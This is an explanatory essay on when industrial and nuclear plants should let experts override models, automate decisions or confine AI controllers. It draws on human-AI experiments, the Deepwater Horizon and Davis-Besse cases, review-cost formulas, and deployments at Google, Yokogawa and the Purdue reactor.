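Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. For example, a formula might predict with 90% confidence that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast should ignore that prediction. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data.

Broken-leg cases also occur in industrial plants. If a technician has just disconnected a transmitter, the operator should disregard a finding that depends on its reading. The disconnection is certain, its effect on the finding is clear, and the model has no way to detect it.

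Most apparent exceptions to a model's findings are not clear-cut. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber the right ones. An expert can nearly always find something unusual about a case and easily think of a reason why it matters, but rarely learns whether it did. If an engineer ignores a recommendation to replace a pump and the pump survives, the override looks wise, though the pump may have had a 30% chance of failing.

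People also discount an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make an error, even when it is still more accurate than the available human alternative. This tendency is called algorithm aversion. Researchers have found the opposite tendency too, algorithm appreciation, in which people without expertise give an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person.

So telling experts to trust the model more, or less, would not solve the problem. In research that *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites, people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites a study by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, which means that c in the earlier formula was low where a high value would have helped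 most.

### Experiments with people and AI together

By the 2020s many researchers were testing the arrangement that plants commonly use, in which a person sees the model's output and then decides. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI systems.

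The results use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64). Compared with whichever of the two was better alone, however, the combination did worse:

| Experiments | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
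| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Accepting or rejecting a recommendation is a decision task, in which people choose from a fixed set of options. Drafting a repair plan is closer to a creation task, in which people produce something open-ended. The apparent gain in creation tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

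The last two rows matter more for expert authority. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which people did two tasks with help from an AI that was 73% accurate on each. In identifying fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

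*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises the question of why, ethical and legal reasons aside, a person should take part in a decision if the AI is better at making it. If only accuracy matters, the person should accept every recommendation and would therefore contribute nothing.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 review were older than today's language models, so its results are partly out of date. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the results. The new review covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the 2024 review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few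 experiments also tested the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 when outlying experiments are excluded.

The 2024 finding that people who are better than the AI gain from its help (by 0.46) now looks less secure. In newer experiments, AI gave people a large advantage over working alone when the AI was the stronger of the two, but not when the person was. This is essentially the same comparison as in 2024, which measured gains against the better of the person or the AI working alone. The newer analysis is exploratory and may change as more studies appear. For now, a plant should not assume that adding a weaker model will make a good expert better.

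The newer review did find better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, but it fits the earlier review's suggestion that AI should do only the parts it is clearly better at. Another promising method is to collect both judgements separately and combine them by a statistical rule. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* tested this on written medical cases and found that the combined diagnoses were more accurate than those of physicians alone or language models alone. This supports using experts' judgement but not giving them the final decision, because the rule made the final choice.

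In other experiments, people improved on a stronger model. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o alone answered 71% of questions correctly, more than the average person, and people working with it did better still. The study attributes this to a skill at getting useful answers from the AI, checking for errors and relying on it to the right degree. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model would make fewer errors for people to find.

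Training might increase that skill. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the studies in the 2024 review and found that most gave people little chance to learn. A typical study had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no information about which answers had been correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback. In the studies with feedback, people working with AI did slightly better than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = 0.12), and in the others they did worse (g = −0.17), although neither figure is clearly different from zero.

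The difference between studies with and without feedback was larger when the AI explained its answers. The effect size (g) was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. This makes sense because an explanation is useful only to someone who has learned when such explanations are wrong. However, no study varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain this result.

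### What carries over to a plant

Participants in an experiment can see hundreds of cases with known answers, but an operator may work for a whole career without seeing the fault that matters most. The premise that people learn when to trust themselves is therefore weakest for rare, serious events. The model's advantage also depends on past cases, though, and three examples of a failure provide little data to train it on. The experimental results apply best to frequent decisions whose correct answers are soon known, such as whether a sensor is faulty.

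Feedback in a plant is also misleading because operators' actions change the outcome. Suppose a model predicts that a tank's pressure will fall below its limit in ten minutes, and the operator increases the nitrogen flow. The pressure stays above the limit, but the model may have been right about what would have happened without the increase. If engineers later train a model on these records without accounting for the operator's action, it may learn that low nitrogen flow is harmless. Nobody can measure the accuracy of the model alone, or of the override, from such records.

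Experiments also usually force people to choose, whereas plant experts can often defer a recommendation and collect more evidence, for example by sending someone to look. The average loss in the meta-analyses doesn't reflect the value of that option or the pressures of real work, such as a schedule, colleagues to persuade and an employer that loses money when production stops.

### Deepwater Horizon

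On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, was preparing to leave BP's Macondo well so that another rig could complete it later. BP was relying on cement at the bottom of the well to keep out oil and gas. Heavy drilling mud was also holding them back, but the crew was about to replace much of it with lighter seawater. The change would lower the pressure at the bottom by about 2,350 pounds per square inch.

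The crew therefore had to test whether the cement would hold without the mud. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the accident for the US president, the crew lowers the pressure in the well to zero, closes the well and waits. If the cement is sound, nothing flows out and the pressure stays at zero. A rise means something is leaking in. At Macondo this was the only test of the bottom cement.

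On the first attempt, the crew could not get the pressure in the drill pipe below 266 psi, and it jumped to 1,262 psi when they closed the pipe. They then noticed fluid leaking past a rubber seal at the sea floor and tightened the seal. The leak was a reasonable explanation for the first result. But they then brought the pressure down to zero twice, and it rose to at least 773 psi the first time and 1,400 psi the second.

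BP's two well site leaders had to decide whether the well had passed. They said that Jason Anderson, an experienced supervisor from the drilling contractor Transocean, attributed the pressure in the pipe to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud above the seal pressed on it and passed pressure to the pipe below. He reportedly said this happened all the time. Anderson died in the accident and could not give his own account. Experts who later examined the theory said that no such effect exists, and that even if it did, lowering the pressure would have removed it.

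One of the well site leaders, Donald Vidrine, was uneasy and insisted on another test through the kill line, a separate pipe to the same space. The two pipes should have shown the same pressure, but the kill line stayed at zero for 30 minutes while the drill pipe stayed at 1,400 psi. Vidrine later recalled asking about the 1,400 psi for so long that the crew found it funny. At 8 p.m. the group declared the test a success. Gas reached the rig less than two hours later, and the explosions killed 11 people.

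The commission concluded that only a leak into the well could have caused the 1,400 psi. Something had probably blocked the kill line, possibly a thick fluid the crew had pumped into the well before the test. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) adds that one more attempt to release the pressure in the drill pipe would probably have exposed the leak.

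The accident is a clear case of a false broken leg, although no computer model was advising the crew. The gauge was right and the rule for reading it was simple, but experienced people persuaded themselves that this case was an exception. Their experience made the mistake easier to make, because colleagues find it hard to dispute someone who claims to have seen something many times.

A fixed rule could have saved the rig only if it refused to pass the well while two gauges that should agree differed by 1,400 psi. A program that checked only the kill line would have passed the well, since the kill line met both criteria.

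The companies had prepared their people badly. Neither had a standard procedure for the test, and nobody had written down what pressures to expect or what would count as a failure. But no manager overruled the well site leaders that evening. They accepted the test even though they had the authority to fail it.

### Davis-Besse

At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, control rods enter the reactor through nozzles in the vessel's thick steel lid. By late 2001, inspectors had found cracks in these nozzles at every other US plant of the same design. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) prepared an order that would have required Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by 31 December. Its owner, FirstEnergy, argued that the plant could run safely until a planned refuelling stop at the end of March. The NRC shelved the order and settled on a shutdown date of 16 February 2002.

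In effect, FirstEnergy was claiming an exception to a strong statistical pattern. The inspection found cracked nozzles. On 5 March, workers repairing them also found, by chance, a cavity in the lid with an area of 20 to 30 square inches, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining was holding back the reactor's pressure, which it was not designed to do.

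A risk estimate had helped to justify the delay. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the estimate was flawed and understated the risk. Even the understated figure was above the level that the NRC generally accepted. The NRC had no guidance for deciding whether a plant should shut down, so it used guidance meant for changes to a plant's licence, and did not always follow it.

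*Regulating the NRC* (Ideastream, 2002) reported the NRC's defence that its staff had judged only the danger from cracked nozzles and would have shut the plant immediately had they known about the hole. This is probably true, but it also shows how narrow the question had become. An NRC brochure, *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, traces the gap to 1993, when the industry concluded, and the NRC agreed, that somebody would notice a leaking nozzle before the acid did serious damage. Experts made that error eight years before anyone discussed the shutdown date.

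People still disagree about how much money influenced the shutdown date. The NRC's Inspector General found that staff had allowed a delay of about six weeks in large part because of the financial effect on FirstEnergy, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, replied for the whole commission that one of the report's five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". An official in the Inspector General's office then told ENR that the report had not accused the staff of sacrificing public safety. FirstEnergy itself clearly had an interest in running the plant until a planned stop.

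Davis-Besse therefore involved two failures that need different remedies. Better evidence or a stricter rule might have corrected the mistaken judgement of 1993. In 2001 the staff's draft order was right, but their agency set it aside. A better model would not have helped those engineers much, because managers who can set aside an engineer's conclusion can set aside a model's too. Both kinds of failure also occurred in the Columbia case, where engineers wrongly discounted an alarming result and managers cancelled the photographs that might have corrected them.

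### When the right to override helps

Mistakes in a plant do not all cost the same. Let L be the harm from following a wrong recommendation and S the harm from overriding a right one. The expert then improves on the model if

c × e × L > f × (1 − e) × S

Take a model that is right 95% of the time and an expert who catches half its errors. Suppose the model recommends carrying on, the expert can override it by stopping to inspect, and an accident costs 20 times as much as an unnecessary stop. The expert could wrongly override about 53% of the model's correct recommendations and still break even with the model alone. Now suppose the model recommends stopping and the expert can override it by carrying on. A correct override then saves only an unnecessary stop, while a wrong one causes an accident, so the expert breaks even only if they wrongly override no more than about 0.13% of the correct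 recommendations, or roughly one in 760.

Allowing experts to be more cautious than the model is therefore valuable even when their judgment is mediocre, at least where stopping is safe and not too expensive. Allowing them to dismiss a warning needs much more support. Where faults are rare and most warnings are false, experts will have to dismiss many warnings, but they should do so because of a new measurement or a known fact with a clear effect, like the disconnected transmitter, and not merely because they can explain the warning away. The bladder effect would have failed this test, and so would FirstEnergy's case for waiting, since only an inspection could have shown that its nozzles were different.

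For everyday decisions, the evidence favours letting experts override a model freely only if they regularly find out whether they were right, and either are at least as good as the model at that particular task or have relevant information it lacks. To check the experts' relative accuracy and whether they get this feedback, a plant can record the expert's judgement and the model's separately and compare both with what inspectors later find. If the model is consistently more accurate, the expert may contribute more by supplying observations than by making the final decision.

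None of this helps if the expert's authority is only formal. An expert does not really have the right to override a model if a manager can quietly postpone the inspections the expert orders.

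## Which decisions can be automated, and which should wait for a person?

Chemical plants and nuclear power stations already automate some of their most serious decisions, such as emergency shutdowns. Purdue University's small research reactor shuts down automatically if certain readings pass their limits, according to *Digital Control System Purdue University*, a description by Curtiss-Wright, which supplied the reactor's controls. So whether a person should make a decision can't depend only on how serious it is.

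### Why an emergency shutdown doesn't wait

The main reason to automate a response is that a person may not have time to make it. Process safety time is the time between a fault and the hazardous event it causes if nothing intervenes. Any response has to finish within that time, and a person needs to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong, choose an action and carry it out. Suppose the storage tank at the formaldehyde plant would collapse ten minutes after its main nitrogen supply failed. The backup supply takes two minutes to start, so the operator would have at most eight minutes to notice, diagnose and decide, which is probably enough. If the tank would collapse after three minutes, the operator would have at most one minute, and the plant would need an automatic response.

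A reactor can leave far less time than that. Each fission releases most of its neutrons at once, but a small share arrive later, after average delays of between a third of a second and 75 seconds. Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, put this share at about 0.75% for the Purdue reactor and give the condition that keeps the reactor dependent on it:

k − 1 < β

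Here k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation, and β is the share of neutrons that arrive late. While the condition holds, the power can change slowly enough for people and ordinary controllers to manage. If it fails, the immediate neutrons can sustain the chain reaction alone, and each generation lasts between a millionth and a ten-thousandth of a second, which is too fast for any operator to respond.

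Speed justifies an automatic shutdown only if the action is not often wrong or dangerous. The rule for a shutdown is short and engineers can test it thoroughly, and stopping is nearly always safe. An unnecessary shutdown loses production and puts some strain on the equipment, but operators can restart the plant.

Automatic actions are riskier when there is no safe state to fall back on. Bye cites the Boeing 737 MAX 8 accidents as a warning about relying on technology without taking people into account. In those accidents, software responded to a wrong reading from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down. The rule was simple and fast, but the aircraft could not be stopped in flight while an engineer checked the reading.

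### What to ask about other decisions

The same considerations apply to any decision a plant might automate: how much harm a mistake could do, how much time there is, whether someone can check the output before acting on it, whether anyone can undo the action, and how completely engineers can specify the task in advance.

The answers can conflict, because a large possible loss is a reason to involve a person and a short process safety time is a reason not to. Where both apply, experts have to decide beforehand, as they do for a safety system. Time also constrains the software. Chen and colleagues point out that the speed a digital twin needs depends on how fast the physical system changes. At Purdue, a detailed simulation of the neutrons first took about two hours and, after some tuning, takes about 18 minutes. That is fast enough for planning an experiment but too slow for steering a reactor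 whose controls update every second, so the twin uses a surrogate model that produces a result within the second.

A model's output is easiest to check when it describes something that already exists. If it shows a valve as closed, a field operator can go and look. A forecast that the pressure will fall in ten minutes is harder to check, and an error in a recommendation to skip an inspection may not be discovered for years. A plant can automate a fairly unreliable step if a quick independent test catches bad results, and that test doesn't have to involve a person.

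Whether an action is reversible also depends on time. An operator can change a set point back but can't recover toxic gas after venting it. Some decisions seem reversible because they change nothing at first. A plant that postpones an inspection can still inspect later, but any damage continues in the meantime, as the acid corrosion did at Davis-Besse.

An emergency shutdown system differs from most of what people now call AI because it follows a specification. In their 2024 paper, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC use "automation" for systems that follow rules fixed in advance, such as reactor protection, and "autonomy" for systems that can respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated. Xia (2026) makes almost the same distinction in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Stuttgart. Xia built systems in which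 language models plan production tasks that nobody had written out step by step, using a digital twin for information on what the equipment is doing and what it can do. The systems completed a high proportion of the tasks, but Xia still lists the need for people in safety-critical conditions as a limitation. Open tasks are hard to test because nobody can list every situation in advance, or the right response to each.

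These considerations can lead to opposite answers for the same equipment. Shutting a reactor down is urgent, simple and safe. Before restarting it after an unexplained shutdown, operators need to find out why it stopped. No fixed rule can fully cover that, and they have time to check because the restart isn't urgent. It therefore makes sense to automate the shutdown and leave the restart to people, even though both use the same control rods.

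### The regulators' four regions

The three regulators sort uses of AI into four regions, based on how much a failure could affect safety or security and how much the AI does without people. Their paper sets no requirements, and they do not claim that this four-region model can quantify risk.

| | AI informs a person's decision | AI acts, with supervision or with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
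| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3: people can verify the output before anyone acts on it, so the plant needs a robust way to do so. Example: help with designing or maintaining safety systems. | Region 4: people may not be able to verify the output in time, so the AI must work or sturdier equipment must limit the damage. Example: AI-optimised control and protection. |
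| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region 1: the plant may have more freedom in how it uses the AI. | Region 2: people have less time to step in, so the plant has to keep the model up to date. |

Whether a decision can be automated or should wait for a person depends mostly on how much time there is to check it. An engineer may be able to verify a control algorithm's output, but if that takes an hour and the algorithm acts every second, the engineer is not a safeguard. A plant can't make these decisions subject to real human review just by adding an approval button.

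The boundary between the rows is harder to place because harm can reach the safety systems indirectly. The regulators give the example of an AI system that analyses maintenance data for a nuclear plant's turbine and determines whether the plant can reduce some of the maintenance. Although the turbine is not part of the reactor, less maintenance may make it shut down unexpectedly more often. When the turbine shuts down, the reactor has too few places to send its heat and may have to shut down too, and it relies on its safety system each time it does.

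A simple formula shows why that matters. If the reactor needs an emergency shutdown N times a year, and the safety system fails with probability q each time, the expected number of failed shutdowns a year is

F = N × q

Suppose N is 1 and q is one in 100,000. If the maintenance cuts raise N to 3, failed shutdowns become three times as likely, even though the safety system has not changed.

An engineer who reviewed each skipped task separately would probably find nothing wrong, because the harm comes from many small reductions together. The plant would have to track the number of turbine shutdowns as well as the recommendations, and decide beforehand how large an increase in shutdowns would make it restore the maintenance. A use first placed in the bottom row of the table may therefore not belong there, and the only way to find out is to trace how a wrong output affects the rest of the plant.

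Keeping a person in the process can also create a safety risk. The regulators describe workers who handle hazardous material through a glove box, a sealed container with gloves built into its walls. Using a robot instead would spare them radiation exposure, and the risk of the robot damaging the container might be negligible by comparison. The designers would still have to plan how to recover if the robot failed.

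### When a review is worth its cost

The regions show where a plant should look harder, but not whether a particular review does enough good. The earlier test for overrides can help with that if it also counts r, the cost of each review, including the delay. Let p be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong one, and h the chance that the reviewer catches it. Let f be the chance that the reviewer rejects a right recommendation, and D the cost of doing so. The review then pays if

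p × h × L > r + (1 − p) × f × D

Suppose a recommendation has a 2% chance of being wrong, and an error could cost $5 million. A review costs $2,000. The reviewer catches 60% of errors but also rejects 5% of correct recommendations, at a cost of $100,000 each. On average, the review prevents a loss of 0.02 × 0.6 × $5 million, or $60,000. It costs an average of $2,000 + 0.98 × 0.05 × $100,000, or $6,900, so it is worth having.

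Suppose the reviewer catches only 5% of the errors, perhaps because they approve nearly everything after months of correct recommendations. The review then prevents an average loss of $5,000 but still costs $6,900, so the plant would be better off without it, even though the possible loss is still $5 million. With these figures, a reviewer has to catch at least 6.9% of errors for the review to be worth its cost. A plant that cannot show its reviewers catch that many has no basis for counting the review as protection.

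The result also depends on how often the model is wrong. With the 60% reviewer, review costs more than it saves once the chance of an error falls below about 0.23%. This chance varies from case to case, so the plant can do better by reviewing only the cases above that threshold than by reviewing all or none. Suppose the model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong on average. 900 of them have very high confidence and a 0.1% chance of error, while the other 100 have a 19.1% chance. Reviewing only those 100 leaves the plant about $3.6 million better off than reviewing all 1,000, because on the other 900 the reviewer's time and wrong rejections cost more than the reviewer saves by catching errors.

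### Letting the model pass a case to a person

Engineers have known a version of this rule for decades. In 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule for machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters. The machine should decline to classify a character when the chance of a mistake is greater than the cost of declining divided by the cost of a mistake. The review rule gives the same answer if the reviewer is perfect. With h equal to 1 and f equal to 0, it becomes

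p > r / L

For a $2,000 review and a $5 million loss, the threshold is 0.04%. The realistic reviewer in the earlier example raised it to 0.23%, and the one who caught 5% of errors would raise it to about 2.7%. The worse the reviewer, the more uncertain the model should be before it sends a case for review.

Chow's rule uses only the model's uncertainty, but a case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the expert. Later researchers, including Madras, Pitassi and Zemel in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, developed methods called learning to defer. The system uses past cases to learn where the expert tends to be right, and refers new cases to the expert when the expert is likely to do better than the model.

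A rule based only on the model's uncertainty can refer different cases to a person than a system that has learned to defer. Suppose a model is 70% likely to be right about a faint vibration in one pump, and engineers are right about such vibrations 60% of the time. The model is 90% likely to be right about a second pump, but a technician has just worked on it, and engineers who know about the work are right 98% of the time. The uncertainty rule would refer the first pump before the second, while the system that has learned to defer would refer only the second, because that is where engineers are more likely than the model to be right.

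A model that defers to experts needs records of whether they were right in comparable cases, and these are scarce for rare faults. Experts' skill also changes. If the plant sends them only unusual cases, they get less practice with ordinary ones, and the system's estimate of their skill goes out of date. Deferral is therefore most promising for frequent decisions. The plant also needs a safe default for when the model passes on a case and nobody answers.

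### What the calculation leaves out

The error rate, p, is usually the least certain number in the rule. If a plant has used a model 200 times without finding an error, and those uses were independent and similar, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1.5%. That limit is far above the 0.23% at which the review stopped being worthwhile. The plant would need about 1,300 correct recommendations in a row to support dropping the review on those grounds.

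Averaging also works poorly for catastrophic losses, because it treats a one-in-a-million chance of a $5 billion accident as equal to a certain loss of $5,000. A company can absorb the $5,000, but the accident might ruin it and kill people who had no say in the calculation. It makes more sense to set a maximum acceptable risk of such an accident first, then compare costs only among the arrangements that stay within it.

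The rule also treats each error as separate. If the reviewer and the model rely on the same faulty sensor, h may be close to zero for the errors that sensor causes, however good the reviewer is on average. The three regulators raise a related concern that a flaw in one AI system serving several reactors could affect them all. Twenty losses of $5 million might be tolerable if they happen separately, but perhaps not if they all happen on one day.

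Finally, r covers the ordinary losses from a delay, but a review that takes longer than the process safety time can itself cause the accident. In that case, the comparison between a review and no review no longer applies, and the plant has to find another way to limit the harm from a wrong output.

### Confinement

A model can be restricted so that even a bad output cannot cause serious harm. Bye calls this confinement and connects it with the questions the US regulator uses to define risk: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Testing can show what can go wrong and how likely it is if the controller has few inputs and outputs. The safety system deals with the consequences. Bye also mentions R. Winther's proposal to ask whether a plant can use AI safely even if the AI itself is not safe.

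Engineers can limit a command's value, how fast it changes, or the effects it would have. The formaldehyde system limited the value, passing on a nitrogen flow only if it lay within an approved range. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) describes a check on effects for a proposed reactor cooled by molten salt. A controller trained by reinforcement learning chooses power targets, and a separate program, called a reference governor, checks each target against the plant's constraints before sending an acceptable set point to the plant.

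Checking an action's predicted effects can allow more useful actions than a fixed limit, but it depends on the prediction being accurate. In the Purdue team's semi-autonomous design (Chatzidakis, 2026), fixed rules first restrict the possible actions. A model forecasts the result of each remaining action, and the system rules out any whose forecast breaks a safety constraint. It then scores the rest and chooses the best. If the forecast is wrong, a dangerous action can pass this check. The fixed rules would still apply, but the final protection has to come from something that doesn't use the forecast.

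That protection must not share the model's sensors either. A relief valve that opens when the pressure in a tank falls too low needs no software or data link, so it still works when both have failed. The regulators likewise advise using the simplest technology that will do the job and having several independent layers of protection, so that safety never depends on just one.

The model's quality matters even when its outputs are well confined. An output can be within its permitted range and still be wrong, as a nitrogen flow of 5 cubic metres an hour would be if the pump needed 6. A poor controller may also push the plant to its limits repeatedly. By the formula from the turbine example, if the controller causes ten times as many emergency shutdowns, there will be about ten times as many failed ones. A plant should therefore count how often the safety system has to correct the model, and take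 control away from the model if the number rises.

People can weaken confinement too, usually for good reasons. An initially cautious limit costs money every day it stops the model from doing something profitable, and somebody will propose widening it. The decision to change the limit determines how much authority the model has, and it deserves at least as much scrutiny as the original installation.

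### Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind reported that machine learning had cut the energy used to cool a data centre by up to 40%. The system recommended settings for equipment such as pumps, chillers and cooling towers, and the operators decided whether to apply them. In 2018 Google and DeepMind announced a version that controlled the cooling directly in several data centres. The operators had found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

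Every five minutes, the new system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and chose the one that would use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. It therefore made 288 decisions a day. If a person spent two minutes reviewing each one, the reviews at one site would take more than nine hours a day, and few of the decisions would matter enough to justify the time.

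The operators kept the authority to set the limits and deliberately made them narrower than the equipment could handle. The system discarded low-confidence actions. It checked each instruction against the operators' constraints, and the local control system checked the instruction again before carrying it out. Conventional control took over if the AI lost its connection or broke a rule, and operators could switch to it at any time. Energy savings grew from about 12% at the start to about 30% over about nine months.

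Cooling is a favourable case for automation. Temperatures usually change slowly, operators can reverse a setting, and a mistake would mainly cost money and damage computers. The decision also came up often enough that operators saw the results of hundreds of recommendations before they stopped approving each one.

### A distillation column in Japan

In early 2022, a reinforcement-learning system from the Japanese automation company Yokogawa controlled part of a distillation column at a working JSR chemical plant for 35 days without a break. It adjusted valves to keep the liquid at a suitable level and the product within its quality standards, while using as much waste heat as possible. These aims conflict, and changes in the weather disturb the column. Conventional controllers could not manage the valves, so operators had been adjusting them by hand, much as in the tank-level case that Bye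 describes.

Yokogawa trained the system on a simulator before connecting it to the plant. After the 35-day test, the system stayed in use for about a year, and in 2023 the plant's owner, by then called ENEOS Materials, adopted it permanently. Yokogawa reported that the system used about 40% less steam than manual control.

The year of operation is stronger evidence than the original test because it covered different seasons and a maintenance shutdown, after which the same model went back into service. The aims were clear, and operators could measure product quality and the liquid level soon after each action. But Yokogawa has published less than Google about the limits on its system and how operators could take over. Another plant would need those details before copying the arrangement.

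### The Purdue reactor

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 2026) announced that a control system spread over several sites had, for the first time, adjusted a research reactor's power remotely, automatically and in real time. The system linked computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft data centre in Virginia. The researchers first used an automatic control loop, then added a model trained by reinforcement learning, which moved an auxiliary rod to smooth out small changes in power. Nobody at the reactor had to move a control rod by hand.

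Theos and colleagues describe the equipment, which apparently includes the same rod. The rod holds indium foil in a sealed plastic container, and a small motor moves it in the reactor pool. It affects the neutrons as a control rod does, but only slightly. Its controller is separate from the reactor's. Data can leave the reactor's control system only through a one-way link, so the digital twin cannot send commands back to it. The twin can command only the auxiliary rod, and one of its control programs plans each movement within limits on the reactor's power, the size of the disturbance and how fast the power may change.

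The operator still controls the main rods, and asks the same twin for a prediction before deciding whether to move one. The twin therefore has different authority over different parts of one reactor. The wiring sets that boundary, so it doesn't depend on the software's own judgement.

This precaution was sensible given the twin's accuracy. In a test that twice raised the reactor to 65% power and lowered it again, the twin's predicted power differed from the measured power by 9.2% on average. Communication delays can also cause errors. The twin has to keep up with a control system that updates every second. In separate tests, sending encrypted data to the twin took about 0.39 seconds on average, which left about 0.61 seconds for everything else. The calculations fitted into that time, but a detailed three-dimensional display of the neutrons sometimes did not. An operator relying on the display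 could therefore see out-of-date information, while an automatic controller using the same calculations would not.

Idaho National Laboratory stresses that the reactor's own safety controls took precedence over the AI throughout the test. Its announcement does not state how long the AI was in control or who at the reactor could have intervened. The consequences of a mistake would also have been small. The reactor produces about as much power as ten microwave ovens use, according to Purdue University's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026).

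The test therefore supports giving AI control of a small, separate actuator in a low-power reactor, but provides little evidence about a commercial power station. Bye suggests that a fully autonomous reactor might be acceptable on a satellite, deep underground in a remote place, or on the Moon. In those places, distance from people limits the harm a wrong decision can do.

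## What happens when control-room operators receive a model's advice?

Most reactors and chemical plants are too close to people for software to make every decision, so operators keep the final say over many faults. They can still get a model's advice on what is wrong and what to do about it. Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested how such advice affects people in their simulated formaldehyde plant, where the storage tank can collapse if its nitrogen supply fails.

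### How the adviser works

The adviser uses an influence diagram to find faults. The diagram is a network of linked probabilities that covers the plant's physical state, the operator's possible actions and the cost of each outcome. It uses intervals rather than exact values. To fill in its table for the tank's pressure, the researchers took 25 values from each interval of nitrogen mass and gas volume, calculated the pressures with the gas law, and counted how many fell into each pressure interval.

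This is why the diagram could recommend only a range for the nitrogen flow, 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. Narrower intervals would give more precise advice but make the tables much larger. A table with ten intervals each for mass, volume and pressure has 1,000 entries, and one with 100 each has a million.

A reinforcement-learning agent supplies the missing precision. During training it tries different actions and receives a penalty that grows as the plant moves away from its targets:

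r = −(|y₁ − s₁| + |y₂ − s₂| + … + |yₘ − sₘ|)

Here each y is a measured value and each s is its target. The adviser discards any value outside the diagram's range because it is hard to inspect how the agent reaches a value. If the agent had chosen 7.5 instead of 5.6, the operator would have seen only "4 to 7".

This check guards against an erratic agent but not against a wrong diagnosis, because the diagram also determines which agent to consult. The experiment also tested the adviser only on faults that the researchers knew about in advance and had prepared for. They could not model the whole plant, so they built a smaller model specifically for one of the three faults.

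### Faster responses

The experiment had 48 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. Of these, 23 worked without the adviser and 25 with it. Both groups had an alarm list and written procedures on a screen. The timing results cover 21 people from each group.

The table gives average times in seconds. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the adviser had no effect.

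| Fault | What the time measures | Without adviser | With adviser | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen control fails | Switching to manual | 276 | 107 | <0.01 |
| | Setting the nitrogen flow | 339 | 259 | 0.07 |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | Switching to manual | 267 | 63 | <0.01 |
| | Switching to the backup supply | 361 | 155 | <0.01 |
| Temperature control fails | Switching to manual | 190 | 117 | 0.14 |
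| | "Response time" | 788 | 680 | 0.08 |

When the main supply failed, people with the adviser switched to the backup almost three and a half minutes sooner than those without it. This was the clearest practical gain, and it matters because the backup takes two minutes to start.

In the hardest scenario, the temperature control failed, alarms flooded in, and the operator had to keep the reactor from overheating until the eighteenth minute. The adviser made no significant difference there. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, define "response time" for this fault as the time of the operator's last action before the temperature spikes, so a longer time is better. If the table uses the same definition, people with the adviser did slightly worse, although this could be due to chance.

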